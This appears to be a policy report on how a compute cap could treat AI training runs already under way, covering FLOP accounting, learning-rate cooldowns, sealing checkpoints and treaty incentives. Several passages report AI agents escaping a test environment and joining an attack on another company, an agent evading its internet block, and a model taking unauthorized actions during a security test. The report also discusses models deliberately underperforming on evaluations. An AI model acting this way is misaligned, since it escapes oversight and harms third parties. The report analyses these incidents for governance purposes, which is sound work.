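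When a model has several parent models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest. If a developer combined ten models of 9×10^26 FLOP each into a mixture of experts (a model that uses only some of its parts for each token), the result would count as 9×10^27 FLOP under the Commission's rule before any further training. Under theirs, it would count as 9×10^26, just below the cap. They conceded that developers could hide compute this way, but saw no sign that the practice would become common and preferred the simpler rule. A cap would give developers a much stronger reason to try it.

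Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters. Erben and colleagues count the computation of any shared ancestor once, then add what each model used after separating. Two models that separated at 6×10^26 FLOP and each reached 7.5×10^26 would produce a merged model of 9×10^26. Adding their reported totals would give 1.5×10^27, which wrongly counts the shared computation twice. But the study's two rules are inconsistent: ten unrelated models count in full if the developer averages them, but as one if it combines them as experts. The Frontier Model Forum adds up the computation of combined models if the developer then trains them together. A simpler rule for a cap would count every operation that shaped the final weights, without counting any twice.

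A run may start from weights that another developer trained. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small team at Thomson Reuters improved the openly released Qwen3.5-397B until it was competitive with recent frontier models. The final run lasted three weeks on at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips, which at 40% utilisation is no more than about 6×10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's model becomes its provider in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. This spares small companies the original developer's duties. If a cap likewise ignored the compute behind other companies' weights, two developers could pass a checkpoint back and forth, and the compute count would restart at zero each time.

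The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, unless the data are publicly accessible. The count includes rejected material, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must include all 100. Erben and colleagues would instead exclude the computation for data that could be reused to train other models, partly because a company that bought the same data would have no computation to declare.

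The difference can be large. If the writing model is the same size as the one in training, and the developer keeps one token in ten, writing takes 20 operations for every 6 used in training, at the rates given in section 1. Over three quarters of the operations would then go uncounted. Even under the Commission's rule, the developer could remove the writing from its total by publishing the data, though competitors could then use the data too.

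### Reinforcement learning and Run D

Erben and colleagues would count the computation a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning, because those attempts depend on the model's state at that moment and have little value for training another model. Their extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so a rule that counted only parameter updates would miss 99.8% of the computation.

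The split between generation and updates is less lopsided for language models, but leaving generation out of the count could still keep Run D within the cap. Suppose its developer generates 15 tokens for every one it trains on. Only a sixth of the planned 6×10^26 FLOP would then go into updates, and counting only that sixth would bring the run's final total to exactly 10^27 FLOP, the most the cap allows.

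If the rule counts all of the reinforcement learning, the result depends on whether this stage belongs to the same run as pretraining.

| | Same run | New run |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP on the cap date | 9×10^26 | 0 |
| FLOP at the end | 1.5×10^27 | 6×10^26 |
| Status on the cap date | In progress, 60% complete | Not started |
| Result | Exceeds the cap by 5×10^26 | Lawful, with 4×10^26 to spare |

If Run D counts as a new run, it needs no completion allowance. Its developer could use the remaining 4×10^26, announce another new run and start again from zero. Under this definition, the cap would limit the compute used in each stage but not the total used to train a model.

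Some existing texts separate the stages, for different reasons. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3×10^25 FLOP. Run D's reinforcement learning uses 20 times that much compute. But the bill attached safety duties to each model, so counting a fine-tuned model as new would have added duties, whereas under a cap it would give the developer a fresh compute limit. Scher and colleagues also separate the two stages, and their lower limit for post-training is the only outright ban of its kind among the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed.

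The stages of training are also becoming harder to separate. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, so it hardly mattered whether the rest counted as part of the same run. In Run D, reinforcement learning accounts for 40% of the compute. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that mix ordinary training text into reinforcement learning batches. If the law favored reinforcement learning, a developer could add some scored tasks to its pretraining and call the whole run reinforcement learning.

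It is therefore better for a cap to treat both stages as one run. This fits the European Commission's broad view of a model's lifecycle, described in section 2. But developers keep updating models for years, so almost any model in use could qualify as a run in progress. A drafter can prevent this by counting later training as part of the run only if the developer had planned it before the cutoff date. Run D's reinforcement learning would qualify, but further training first proposed a month after that date would not.

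### What the developer should declare

The EU has already asked for something like a list of unfinished runs. The European Commission expected any developer that was training a model above 10^25 FLOP on 2 August 2025, for later release in the EU, to notify it within two weeks. The notice had to give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the method. Erben and colleagues would add the chips assigned to each stage, their expected utilisation, the shortest and longest likely duration, and a timetable. A declaration for a compute cap, filed on the cutoff date, could extend these lists as follows:

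- the developer, the owner and location of the chips, and the branch it wants to complete
- the date of the first weight update, and the number of total and active parameters in the full-size model
- the first checkpoint above 10^25 FLOP and the latest one, each with its date, its loss and a hash (a short code computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters it)
- every earlier model whose weights the run inherited, with its owner and its FLOP
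- FLOP used so far in each stage, calculated from the hardware and from the model, with the precision of the arithmetic
- planned compute, meaning the total FLOP the run will use, divided by stage, with an end date and a budget or similar document from before the cutoff date
- the amount of synthetic data generated and kept, and the model that wrote it
- all computation left out of the total, such as lost work, trials and discarded branches

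Examiners must be able to check these entries because current rules rely on developers' own figures, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *FLOP Around and Find Out* also argues that rival governments cannot assume compliance.

Some difference between the hardware total and the model total is normal. Across 23 comparisons, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, and they suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. They propose averaging the two totals, but the main text of their study uses the geometric mean and its annex uses the harmonic mean. For a run with estimates of 8×10^26 and 1.3×10^27 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.02×10^27 and the harmonic mean is 9.9×10^26, so the run would break a cap of 10^27 FLOP under the first method but not the second.

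Ordinary mistakes can produce much bigger gaps. Qwen3.5-397B activates only 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters for each token, so a developer that used the larger number would overstate its compute by a factor of 23. Applying a chip's 16-bit peak speed to an 8-bit run roughly halves the compute estimated from hardware use. Developers save memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, which can increase the computation by as much as a third. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this recomputation from the total, but the chips' activity logs may include it.

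The permitted margins of error are wide for a legal limit. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%, while the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Under the wider margin, a developer could report 8×10^26 FLOP in good faith for a run that actually used 1.04×10^27.

Developers could deliberately misreport compute in either direction. Under the EU's rules, the main temptation is to under-report it to stay below the threshold. A developer that wants a completion allowance may instead over-report, either to make a token start (a run begun on a trivial scale just to meet the deadline) look serious or to get a larger allowance for an inflated plan. An examiner should look for an old checkpoint under a new name, or a stage of reinforcement learning that appears in no budget from before the cutoff date. A developer might also count the same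 chips towards two runs at once. This should be the easiest trick to catch, because the total chip-hours in a company's declarations cannot exceed what its chips could have supplied.

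## What is lost when a run is stopped partway

Stopping a run destroys very little. If Run A's developer shuts it down on day 48, the company still has the latest checkpoint, the training data, the code and all 970,000 H100-equivalents. But it doesn't have a finished model, and how much that matters depends largely on how the company planned the end of the run.

### The checkpoint and the chips

Training software typically stores about 14 bytes for each parameter, which hold the parameter itself and running averages that help set the next adjustment. A full checkpoint of a 5-trillion-parameter model is therefore about 70 terabytes, which fits on one storage server. The developer can resume training from it a month or three years later, if the law allows it at that point.

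The checkpoint loses value while the run is stopped, because training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, a new run of 10^27 FLOP, which the cap allows, could match Run A's 1.6×10^27 after about five months and the planned 4×10^27 after about 15 months. On these assumptions, Run A's developer loses a lead of a little over a year if the stop is permanent, and less if methods improve faster.

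The chips can run existing models for customers or train smaller ones below the cap. At $2 per chip-hour, Run A's cluster costs about $47 million a day, so the remaining 72 days would have cost $3.4 billion. The developer can now put that capacity to other uses, and loses the money only if the chips stand idle. (Whether the $2.2 billion already spent gives it a claim to finish is a separate question.)

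### Why an unfinished model underperforms

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the parameters. A high rate makes fast progress, but the parameters keep overshooting their best values, so developers lower the rate towards the end to let them settle. The performance of a checkpoint saved before then understates what the training has achieved.

For years, most developers lowered the rate along a cosine curve:

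rate(t) = r_min + ½ × (r_max − r_min) × (1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the time since training began (ignoring a short warm-up), T is the planned length of the run, r_max is the peak rate and r_min is the final rate, often a tenth of the peak. Because T appears in the formula, the developer must choose the run's length in advance. If Run A followed this curve over 120 days, its rate on day 48 would still be 69% of the peak.

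A developer can instead hold the learning rate constant for most of the run and then reduce it quickly in a cooldown. The developer doesn't need to know the run's final length until the cooldown starts.

In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, Hägele and colleagues (2024) tested whether a constant learning rate with a final cooldown performs as well as a cosine schedule. They trained a 210-million-parameter model under both schedules for several different lengths, with the cooldown taking up the last 20% of steps in the constant-rate runs. The final losses matched the best cosine runs almost exactly. With a 124-million-parameter model, the constant-rate schedule overtook cosine when the cooldown took up between 10% and 20% of the steps, and extending the cooldown beyond about 20% improved the results little. In one longer run, a 5% cooldown was nearly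 enough to match cosine.

The two schedules also scored almost the same on common benchmarks. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 46.20 with a linear cooldown and 46.26 with cosine. Hägele and colleagues note that a developer can go back to any checkpoint saved during the constant phase and start a cooldown from there. Extending a finished cosine run is harder because the learning rate ends too low for much further progress, and raising it again makes the loss jump.

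They also tried averaging the parameters from successive stretches of training instead of cooling down. This improved the constant-rate model without any extra training, but less than a cooldown did. Run A's developer could do the same after stopping if it had saved enough checkpoints, although a strict regulator might still count the averaging as training.

These experiments were very small by current standards. The largest trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 460 billion tokens, using about 3×10^21 FLOP. Run A has used more than 500,000 times as much by the cap date. Later work supports the general finding, but mostly at small scale. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) found that a mathematical bound from a much simpler kind of problem shows the same sudden improvement during the cooldown.

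*IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, gives a loss of 3.188 with no cooldown and 3.125 with a 20% cooldown, the same as with a cosine schedule. But a 10% cooldown gave 3.234, worse than no cooldown at all. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results and suggests that results from single runs are noisy.

Part of the improvement can also come from the data, because developers often save their best text for the end of training. *MiniLingua* (2025), which describes a small model for European languages, attributes the sharp fall in loss during the model's cooldown to the better text used there. Hägele and colleagues kept the same data mixture throughout and still saw the loss fall sharply, so lowering the learning rate helps by itself. A developer that stops before the cooldown may lose both benefits.

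### What large runs use now

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) says that mainstream projects have recently adopted the flexible schedule, and that its constant phase often lasts weeks or months. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, calls the schedule the new standard for large-scale pretraining, with the cooldown in the last 10–20% of steps. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) gives the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Kimi as examples of developers that use it.

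Large runs don't always use a 20% cooldown. According to its 2025 report on K2, the Kimi team held the learning rate constant for 10 trillion tokens, then lowered it over another 5.5 trillion, about 35% of the total. K2 used roughly 3×10^24 FLOP, which is much closer to the example runs than any of the academic experiments were, but still less than a thousandth of the compute planned for Run A.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about their learning-rate schedules, but even a run on a cosine schedule might not be much harder to end early. On day 48, Run A's developer could abandon the cosine curve and lower the learning rate from 69% of its peak to zero over the next couple of weeks. This would probably work about as well as an ordinary cooldown, because the rate would still be high when the decline began.

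### Finishing Runs A and B early

A run that has used U operations at a constant learning rate needs U × c/(1 − c) more for its cooldown to make up a share c of the final total. For Run A, a 20% cooldown needs 1.6×10^27 × 0.2/0.8, or 4×10^26 FLOP. The table applies the formula to cooldowns of different lengths, working backwards from the cap for Run B.

| Cooldown as a share of the final total | Extra FLOP for Run A | Extra days for Run A | Point at which Run B must start its cooldown | Days after the cap date |
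|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8×10^25 | 2.5 | 9.5×10^26 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 1.8×10^26 | 5 | 9×10^26 | 12 |
| 20% | 4×10^26 | 12 | 8×10^26 | 9 |
| 35% | 8.6×10^26 | 26 | 6.5×10^26 | 4.5 |

Run B's developer doesn't need special permission. With a 20% cooldown, it can train at the constant learning rate for nine more days, cool the model down for six, and finish at exactly 10^27 FLOP. In practice it should start the cooldown a little sooner, to leave room for post-training. A basic round of post-training takes little computation compared with a run of this size, but a large reinforcement learning program like Run D's would not fit.

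The resulting model would be too big for the amount of training it got. Run B's developer chose 5 trillion parameters for a run of 133 trillion tokens, but the model would be trained on only 33 trillion. A developer who planned for the cap from the start and used the same ratio of tokens to parameters would have chosen about 2.5 trillion parameters and 67 trillion tokens. Run B's model, with twice as many parameters, would cost about twice as much to serve.

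Run A is already over the cap, so its developer can't do the same. A 20% cooldown would take 12 days, cost about $560 million and bring the total to 2×10^27, twice the limit. It would be lawful only under a completion allowance, such as one for the cooldown alone.

The raw checkpoint may be more useful than its loss suggests. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models that skipped the cooldown did better after training on example answers. If that held for frontier models, a developer with a small compute allowance might do better to use it for post-training than for a cooldown. But a strict stop would also prohibit post-training, so Run A's developer could neither cool the model down nor turn it into an assistant.

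The developers of Runs C and D lose less. Run C's developer loses an hour of work and can redesign the model to fit the cap. Each checkpoint from Run D's reinforcement learning is a usable model, so its developer could release the last one made below the cap.

### What the last 60% of Run A would have added

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of data. The best-known one comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind:

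loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training cannot bring the loss below 1.69, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Epoch AI later refitted the law to data recovered from the paper's charts and got a higher minimum loss of 1.82 and a data term that shrinks faster. The table applies both versions to Run A, which has 5 trillion parameters.

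| Total FLOP when Run A ends | Training tokens | Predicted loss, original fit | Predicted loss, Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6×10^27 (cap date) | 53 trillion | 1.768 | 1.856 |
| 2×10^27 (after a 12-day cooldown) | 67 trillion | 1.765 | 1.854 |
| 4×10^27 (as planned) | 133 trillion | 1.755 | 1.850 |

The last 60% of the run would have lowered the loss by 0.8% under the original fit and 0.3% under the refit. By comparison, GPT-4.5's loss was about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, though on a different test text. These percentages are small partly because most of the loss is a floor that no amount of training can remove. Under both fits, the last 60% would have removed 15–17% of the loss still above that floor.

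The law describes runs that end with a low learning rate, so the first row is too favorable to an uncooled checkpoint, though it is unclear by how much. In *IMU-1*, skipping the cooldown raised the loss by 2%, several times the predicted effect of Run A's last 60%. But small models have losses further above the floor. If the floor were 1.69 for that model too, the cooldown removed only about 4% of its remaining error, much less than the 15–17% at stake in Run A. Twelve more days would recover most of what Run A's developer stands to lose if the first comparison holds for large models, but only a fairly small part if the second does.

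All these predictions extrapolate far beyond the data behind them. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to more than 400 models with at most about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Run A's model has around 300 times as many parameters, and its plan calls for over 250 times as many tokens. Even training their largest model on their largest dataset would have used only about 5×10^22 FLOP, or 1/80,000 of the compute planned for Run A. Architectures and data have also changed since 2022. The table is good evidence that returns diminish over a run, but we can't tell from it whether the full model would have had some important ability that the model from the shorter run lacks.

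### Interruptions are routine

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists 466 interruptions in 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s. Of these, 47 were planned for maintenance and similar work. The other 419, about one every three hours, were unexpected, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Automated systems handled nearly all of them, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

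Developers have since become better at keeping runs going despite failures. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month run on 9,600 chips had spent 97% of its time training. This improvement was necessary because failures become more frequent as clusters grow. At the failure rate per chip that Meta saw, a cluster of 970,000 H100s would suffer an unexpected failure about every three minutes. Training on that scale would require software that saves progress constantly and replaces broken machines within moments.

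A legal stop is easier to manage than a hardware failure because the developer knows the date and can save a checkpoint just beforehand, so no work is lost. A long stop may cause difficulties if staff move to new projects or software changes, but the half-trained model would be unharmed.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

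OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped frontier models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it then cleared these workloads one by one. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, and that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

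The company had to stop training again a month later. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. An OpenAI staff member quoted in Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) said that all inference for the company's most capable models had stopped. Stopping inference also stops reinforcement learning, because the model can't generate attempts. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

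Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

Both companies therefore stopped frontier training partway through and continued afterwards. OpenAI's account describes a pause in reinforcement learning and doesn't mention halting a pretraining run, so it is better evidence about Run D than about Run A. The pauses were also short and voluntary, and the companies expected to resume, whereas a developer that stops because of a cap may never be allowed to.

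Neither company has said how much its pause cost. OpenAI wrote only that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told *Fortune* that the computation OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the pause itself. Leaving all its chips idle for two weeks would cost Run A's developer about $650 million. OpenAI's pause probably cost far less than idling its whole fleet for that long would have, since many of its chips were in use for other work. Some of its costs will continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring now adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitors.

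In November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, and Lotz reports that it would wait longer if necessary. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the delay. In the same passage, Amodei measures the loss in time, calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to alignment and other work, and that its current models remained available.

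The delay may have set Anthropic back less than Amodei's description suggests. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway, which outsiders can't check. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) modeled a six-week delay in pretraining while other research continued. Dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Investors didn't seem worried either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's share price is weak evidence of how much a delay sets a company back.

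A developer that postpones a run can still change the plan. If a cap of 10^27 FLOP took effect before January, Anthropic could choose a smaller model and train it properly within the limit. Run A's developer has already used 1.6×10^27 FLOP to train a model designed for 4×10^27, and can't shrink the model without more computation.

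## The options, from stopping at once to full completion

A government could order Run A's developer to stop training and delete its checkpoint, or it could let the run finish at four times the cap. The table shows these two options and seven in between. The fixed amount (5×10^26 FLOP) and the deadline (60 days) are illustrative, and both runs continue at their usual pace.

| Treatment | Run A | Run B |
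|---|---|---|
| Stop and delete | Nothing left | Nothing left |
| Stop and seal the checkpoint | 1.6×10^27 FLOP, locked away | 5×10^26, locked away |
| Continue only to the cap | Stops at 1.6×10^27 | 10^27 after 15 days |
| Cooldown only | 2×10^27 after 12 days | 10^27 after 15 days, cooldown included |
| Fixed extra amount | 2.1×10^27 after 15 days | 1.5×10^27 after 30 days |
| Completion by a deadline | 3.6×10^27 after 60 days | 2.5×10^27 after 60 days |
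| Completion, with the model withheld until assessed | 4×10^27 after 72 days, then a wait | 4×10^27 after 105 days, then a wait |
| Case-by-case approval | Anything from 1.6×10^27 to 4×10^27 | Anything from 10^27 to 4×10^27 |
| Full completion | 4×10^27 after 72 days | 4×10^27 after 105 days |

The first two treatments make little sense for Run B. Its developer could escape them by cutting the planned run to 10^27 FLOP, the size of run that any company could lawfully start under the cap. These treatments therefore matter mainly for Run A.

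### Deleting or sealing the checkpoint

In theory, deletion adds the least risk, because no model above the cap remains. Run A's developer loses $2.2 billion worth of training and any chance of resuming the run if governments later raise the cap.

Nobody can check that a developer has deleted a model's weights. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls this an unsolved problem. Developers spread copies of a model across many chips during training and save numerous checkpoints. Even with tamper-proof logs, a developer might be able to extract the weights from its own hardware. Run A's weights take up about 10 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one large drive. Only honest developers would lose their work, and a rival government couldn't tell which developers were honest.

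Sealing the checkpoint is less drastic than deleting it. The developer encrypts it under two keys, keeps one key, gives the other to the regulator or a foreign government, and deletes all other copies. Inspectors can compare the sealed file's hash with the one in the developer's declaration. The developer could still hide a copy, but it has less reason to, because it continues to own something valuable and may get it back.

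*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a data center that rival states verify together and that can run computations without exposing private data. The data center is meant for checking compliance with AI rules in general, but it would also be a sensible place to store sealed checkpoints. Building the whole verification scheme could take a few years, so a cap that takes effect sooner would need something cruder, such as a guarded vault with two locks.

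How much could a cheat do with a hidden copy? Continuing the training would be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers as small as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A secret cluster of that size would need over three years for Run A's 12-day cooldown, and 19 years for the rest of the plan. (A minimal 5% cooldown would take about eight months, which is less reassuring.)

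Running the checkpoint as it stands would be much easier than finishing its training. Its weights would fit in the memory of roughly 60 to 125 H100s, depending on the precision, and Scher and colleagues expect that clusters below 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A seal combined with monitoring of large clusters would therefore protect fairly well against someone finishing the model but poorly against someone running it.

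If a rule stops the training but doesn't seal the checkpoint, the developer could still sell access to the raw checkpoint or use it to generate training data for a new model below the cap. Unless the cap also counted the compute used to train the model that generated the data, the new model would be lawful and still gain some of the benefit of Run A's extra training.

### Letting the run go a little further

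If every run may continue only to the cap, the rule adds no risk beyond what the cap already allows, and inspectors can check Run B exactly as they would check a new run. But the result is harsh, because the developers of Runs A and B both started lawfully, 33 days apart, and only one of them ends up with a usable model.

Allowing a cooldown would fix this, but the finished model would have used four times as much compute as xAI used for Grok 4. Inspectors would also have to read the training code and logs to check that the extra training is really a cooldown, because the chips look equally busy at any learning rate. Limiting the amount of extra training would be simpler. A cooldown that takes up the last 20% of a run needs a quarter of the computation already used, so the regulator could allow that much and let the developer decide how to use it.

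That formula gives the largest allowance to whoever has trained the most, whereas a fixed allowance gives every qualifying run the same amount. An allowance of 5×10^26 FLOP would cover Run A's cooldown and leave 10^26 FLOP for post-training, and it is exactly what Run D needs to complete its reinforcement learning. Governments would also know the maximum extra compute in advance, since ten qualifying runs could use at most 5×10^27 FLOP in total.

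A deadline is the easiest of these limits to check, because it only requires confirming that the cluster has stopped training by day 61. But it limits time rather than computation, which is the source of the risk. Sixty days at Run A's usual pace allows 2×10^27 FLOP, four times the fixed amount, and a developer that could double its cluster would finish the whole plan in 36 days. Deadlines therefore favor the companies with the most chips. They also encourage developers to rush the last weeks of training, when they ought to be testing the model carefully.

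### Finishing the model

Under full completion, the developer spends another $3.4 billion and gets the model it planned, so it loses nothing. Inspectors only need to make sure the run stays within the total compute the developer declared. But this option adds the most risk, because the model would have eight times the training compute of Grok 4.

A regulator could let the run finish but lock up the model until assessors had tested it. This would let them measure what the model can do, which FLOP indicate only roughly. MIRI objects that a dangerous model already exists by the time anyone can test it, and may be impossible to contain. Barnett adds that governments would then have to monitor the developer's inference and watch for theft of the weights, and that even this might come too late.

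Withholding would also have to start before training ends, because a model may run code and use tools during reinforcement learning. It would have to cover the developer's own staff too, or a company could keep the model off the market while using it to speed up its next round of AI research.

The assessment is another weak point. PauseAI, a campaign group, would allow deployment only of models without dangerous capabilities, but it warns against relying fully on evaluations. A developer with $5.6 billion invested in a model would have a strong incentive to make it look harmless. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch deliberate underperformance on AI research tasks by training the model further on such tasks and by having AI reviewers search the company's work for evidence of it.

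After a model passes, inspectors must confirm that the model in use is the one they tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists this among the claims that verification tools could make provable. Amodo builds such tools, so it stands to gain from their use.

If the assessors never clear the model, the developer will have paid another $3.4 billion for something it can't use. Because of that risk, many developers would probably prefer a cooldown and a smaller model they could sell at once.

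Case-by-case approval lets a regulator consider every relevant factor, including how well a company guards its weights. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) finds that conditions for relaxing a cap tend to be hard to verify when they track the real risk. The same trade-off applies here. A fixed number of FLOP is easy to verify but is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. A panel of experts might judge the danger better, but the two governments could disagree about the panel.

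Discretion is also easier to abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that individual risk assessments give a government more room to punish a company it dislikes, which it can't do with a uniform compute rule. The problem is worse between states. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, criticizes the plan for leaving disputes over training methods to presidents who "bargain and threaten". The critic doubts that states would sign an agreement with no procedure for settling them. One of the scenario's authors replied that handling cases individually would still be better than the present situation.

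That may be true of a long-term agreement, but an unfinished run can't wait long. If Run A's chips stood idle during a one-month dispute, the developer would lose about $1.4 billion. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, either superpower could prolong the dispute by using its veto.

### The case for stopping

If Run A were completed, it would probably produce the most capable model in the world, and the cap would forbid anyone else from training one with as much compute. A law meant to restrain frontier developers would then protect the current leader's position.

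How long the protection lasts depends on how fast training methods improve. At the threefold yearly pace assumed in section 4, it would last about 15 months if Run A were finished and about seven and a half months if the run got only a cooldown. Barnett cites estimates of yearly progress from threefold to sixtyfold. At sixtyfold, the protection for the finished run would last four months.

These figures assume that nobody tightens the cap. If regulators lowered it every year to offset better methods, as they must for it to keep limiting capability, lawful models would never catch up. Strict limits on research, which Scher and colleagues want, would have much the same effect. The better a cap works, the longer an exempted model stays ahead, which is probably the strongest argument against generous allowances.

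However, an article in Lawfare argues that knowledge is hard to contain and that a leader's advances often help its competitors catch up. The AI Futures Project likewise attributes much of China's progress to American algorithms and to training on the outputs of American models. Rivals could learn from Run A's model in the same way if its developer sold access, but they would learn much less if the company kept it for internal use. A rule that banned sales but permitted internal use would therefore protect the developer's lead best, though a drafter should want the opposite.

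Supporters of a strict stop can also argue, correctly, that risk depends on the finished model, not on when its training began. A model trained with 4×10^27 FLOP is no safer because its developer did the first 40% before the cap date. Whether this rules out an exception depends on the purpose of the cap. MIRI distinguishes between preventing superintelligence and preventing any advance beyond today's best models. If the aim is to stop all advances, finishing Run A immediately defeats it. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, one limited exception might do no harm, provided the dangerous level is well above 4×10^27 FLOP. But MIRI thinks nobody knows where that level is, so it set its own cap below existing models.

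A government that only wants to slow progress can estimate how much delay it would lose by making an exception for runs already in progress. At threefold yearly progress, full completion gives developers a model 15 months before they could otherwise have trained it lawfully. A cooldown gives them one early by about half as long. Such a government might reasonably allow a cooldown but refuse full completion.

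Exceptions also complicate enforcement. If no run may exceed the cap, inspectors who find 970,000 H100-equivalents in training after the first month know that something is wrong. If one such run has permission, they must find out what every part of the cluster is doing, because the exempt run could hide a second one.

### The case for allowances

A government with a large run under way may refuse to sign, or delay the cap date until the run is over, as Japan held out to keep a nearly finished battleship in the naval talks of 1921–22. Run A needs only another 72 days, and treaty negotiations can easily last that long without anyone admitting to a deliberate delay.

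Every other developer also keeps training during the delay. If the cap date slips by 72 days, Run A finishes at 4×10^27 FLOP, Run B reaches 2.9×10^27 and Run C reaches 2.4×10^27. At ten new starts a year, about two more large runs begin. The owners of all these runs then have the same reason to stall. If the negotiators had offered a cooldown on the original date, Run A would have ended at 2×10^27 and the others at 10^27. Insisting on a strict stop could therefore produce more and larger models above the cap.

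Some evidence suggests that leaders would resist losing their position. Anthropic has urged American policymakers to lock in the country's lead, partly by tightening restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any AI treaty, partly because, they argue, slowing everyone else down would benefit the country that is behind. Scher and colleagues, who support a treaty, admit that their proposal would give up the American lead.

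A government negotiating a cap presumably fears a catastrophe, and a few billion dollars is a small price for avoiding one, so it might not abandon the agreement over one run. Finke assumes that states with a stronger belief in large-scale AI risk will care less about preserving their sovereignty. A government with no such fear probably wouldn't sign in exchange for a 12-day cooldown. The offer matters for governments that are worried enough to accept a cap but not enough to give up their best model. Nobody knows how many governments would be in that position.

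The other argument for allowances is that a few known runs are easy to watch. On the illustrative figures in section 1, three to six runs above the cap would be under way at once. Scher and colleagues want on-site inspections of medium-sized runs and would give their coalition the right to request checkpoints. Regulators could extend both measures to exempt runs. The AI Futures Project would add auditors with the same access as privileged employees. Amodo hopes to make it possible to prove that a run is using the agreed code and data.

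Close watching should work reasonably well for 72 days, but the finished model may last for years and needs only about a hundred chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) focuses on large pretraining runs but warns that substantial danger will probably come from later training and from the use of existing models. Close watching is a good argument for an allowance only if governments continue it for as long as the model exists. They would also have to decide whether the developer may retrain an exempted model later.

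### Two states with runs at different stages

Suppose State A has Run A in progress and State C has Run C in progress, on equal numbers of chips, when the cap takes effect in both states, and State A is 48 days ahead. The real gap between the leading countries is larger. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the best Chinese models lagged by several months or more.

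The next table shows the largest model each state could get from its current run, or from a lawful new run if it must stop the current one. The last column converts the difference into time, assuming training efficiency triples each year.

| Treatment | State A's model (FLOP) | State C's model (FLOP) | State A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and delete | 10^27, from a new run | 10^27 | None, and it loses 48 days of work |
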